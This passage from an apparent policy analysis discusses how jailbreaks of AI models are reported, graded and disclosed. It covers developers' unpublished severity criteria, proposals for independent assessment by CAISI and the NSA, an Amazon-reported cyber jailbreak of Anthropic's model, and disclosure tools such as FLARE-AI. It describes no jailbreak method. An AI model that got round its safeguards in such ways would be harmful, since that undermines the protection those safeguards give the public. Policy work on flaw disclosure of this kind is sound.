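A company that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to grade them leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, but often use unpublished criteria. They add that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, has its severity ratings disputed by them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria and the right to appeal to an independent expert. Resilient Cyber wants a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets standards for software security, to take over the severity scale. Its author also has an interest in the outcome, as a founding member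 of OWASP's project for scoring AI flaws.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, assess how serious it is and decide when to tell the public. This would have helped in June, when the order came less than a day after Amazon's call, which left little time to test several models carefully. But the government had political as well as technical quarrels with Anthropic, and an official assessment would be convincing only if outsiders could see the evidence. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

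Researchers who find a software flaw normally tell its maker first. Kahn found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic about the jailbreak, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond before the White House heard. Anthropic later set up a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which also lets researchers warn other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this programme is more open than Anthropic's older one for weapons-related jailbreaks because of pressure from the shutdown rather than the severity of the risk.

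They also suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. In July, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the centre that already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The company that made the model still decides whether to repair the flaw.
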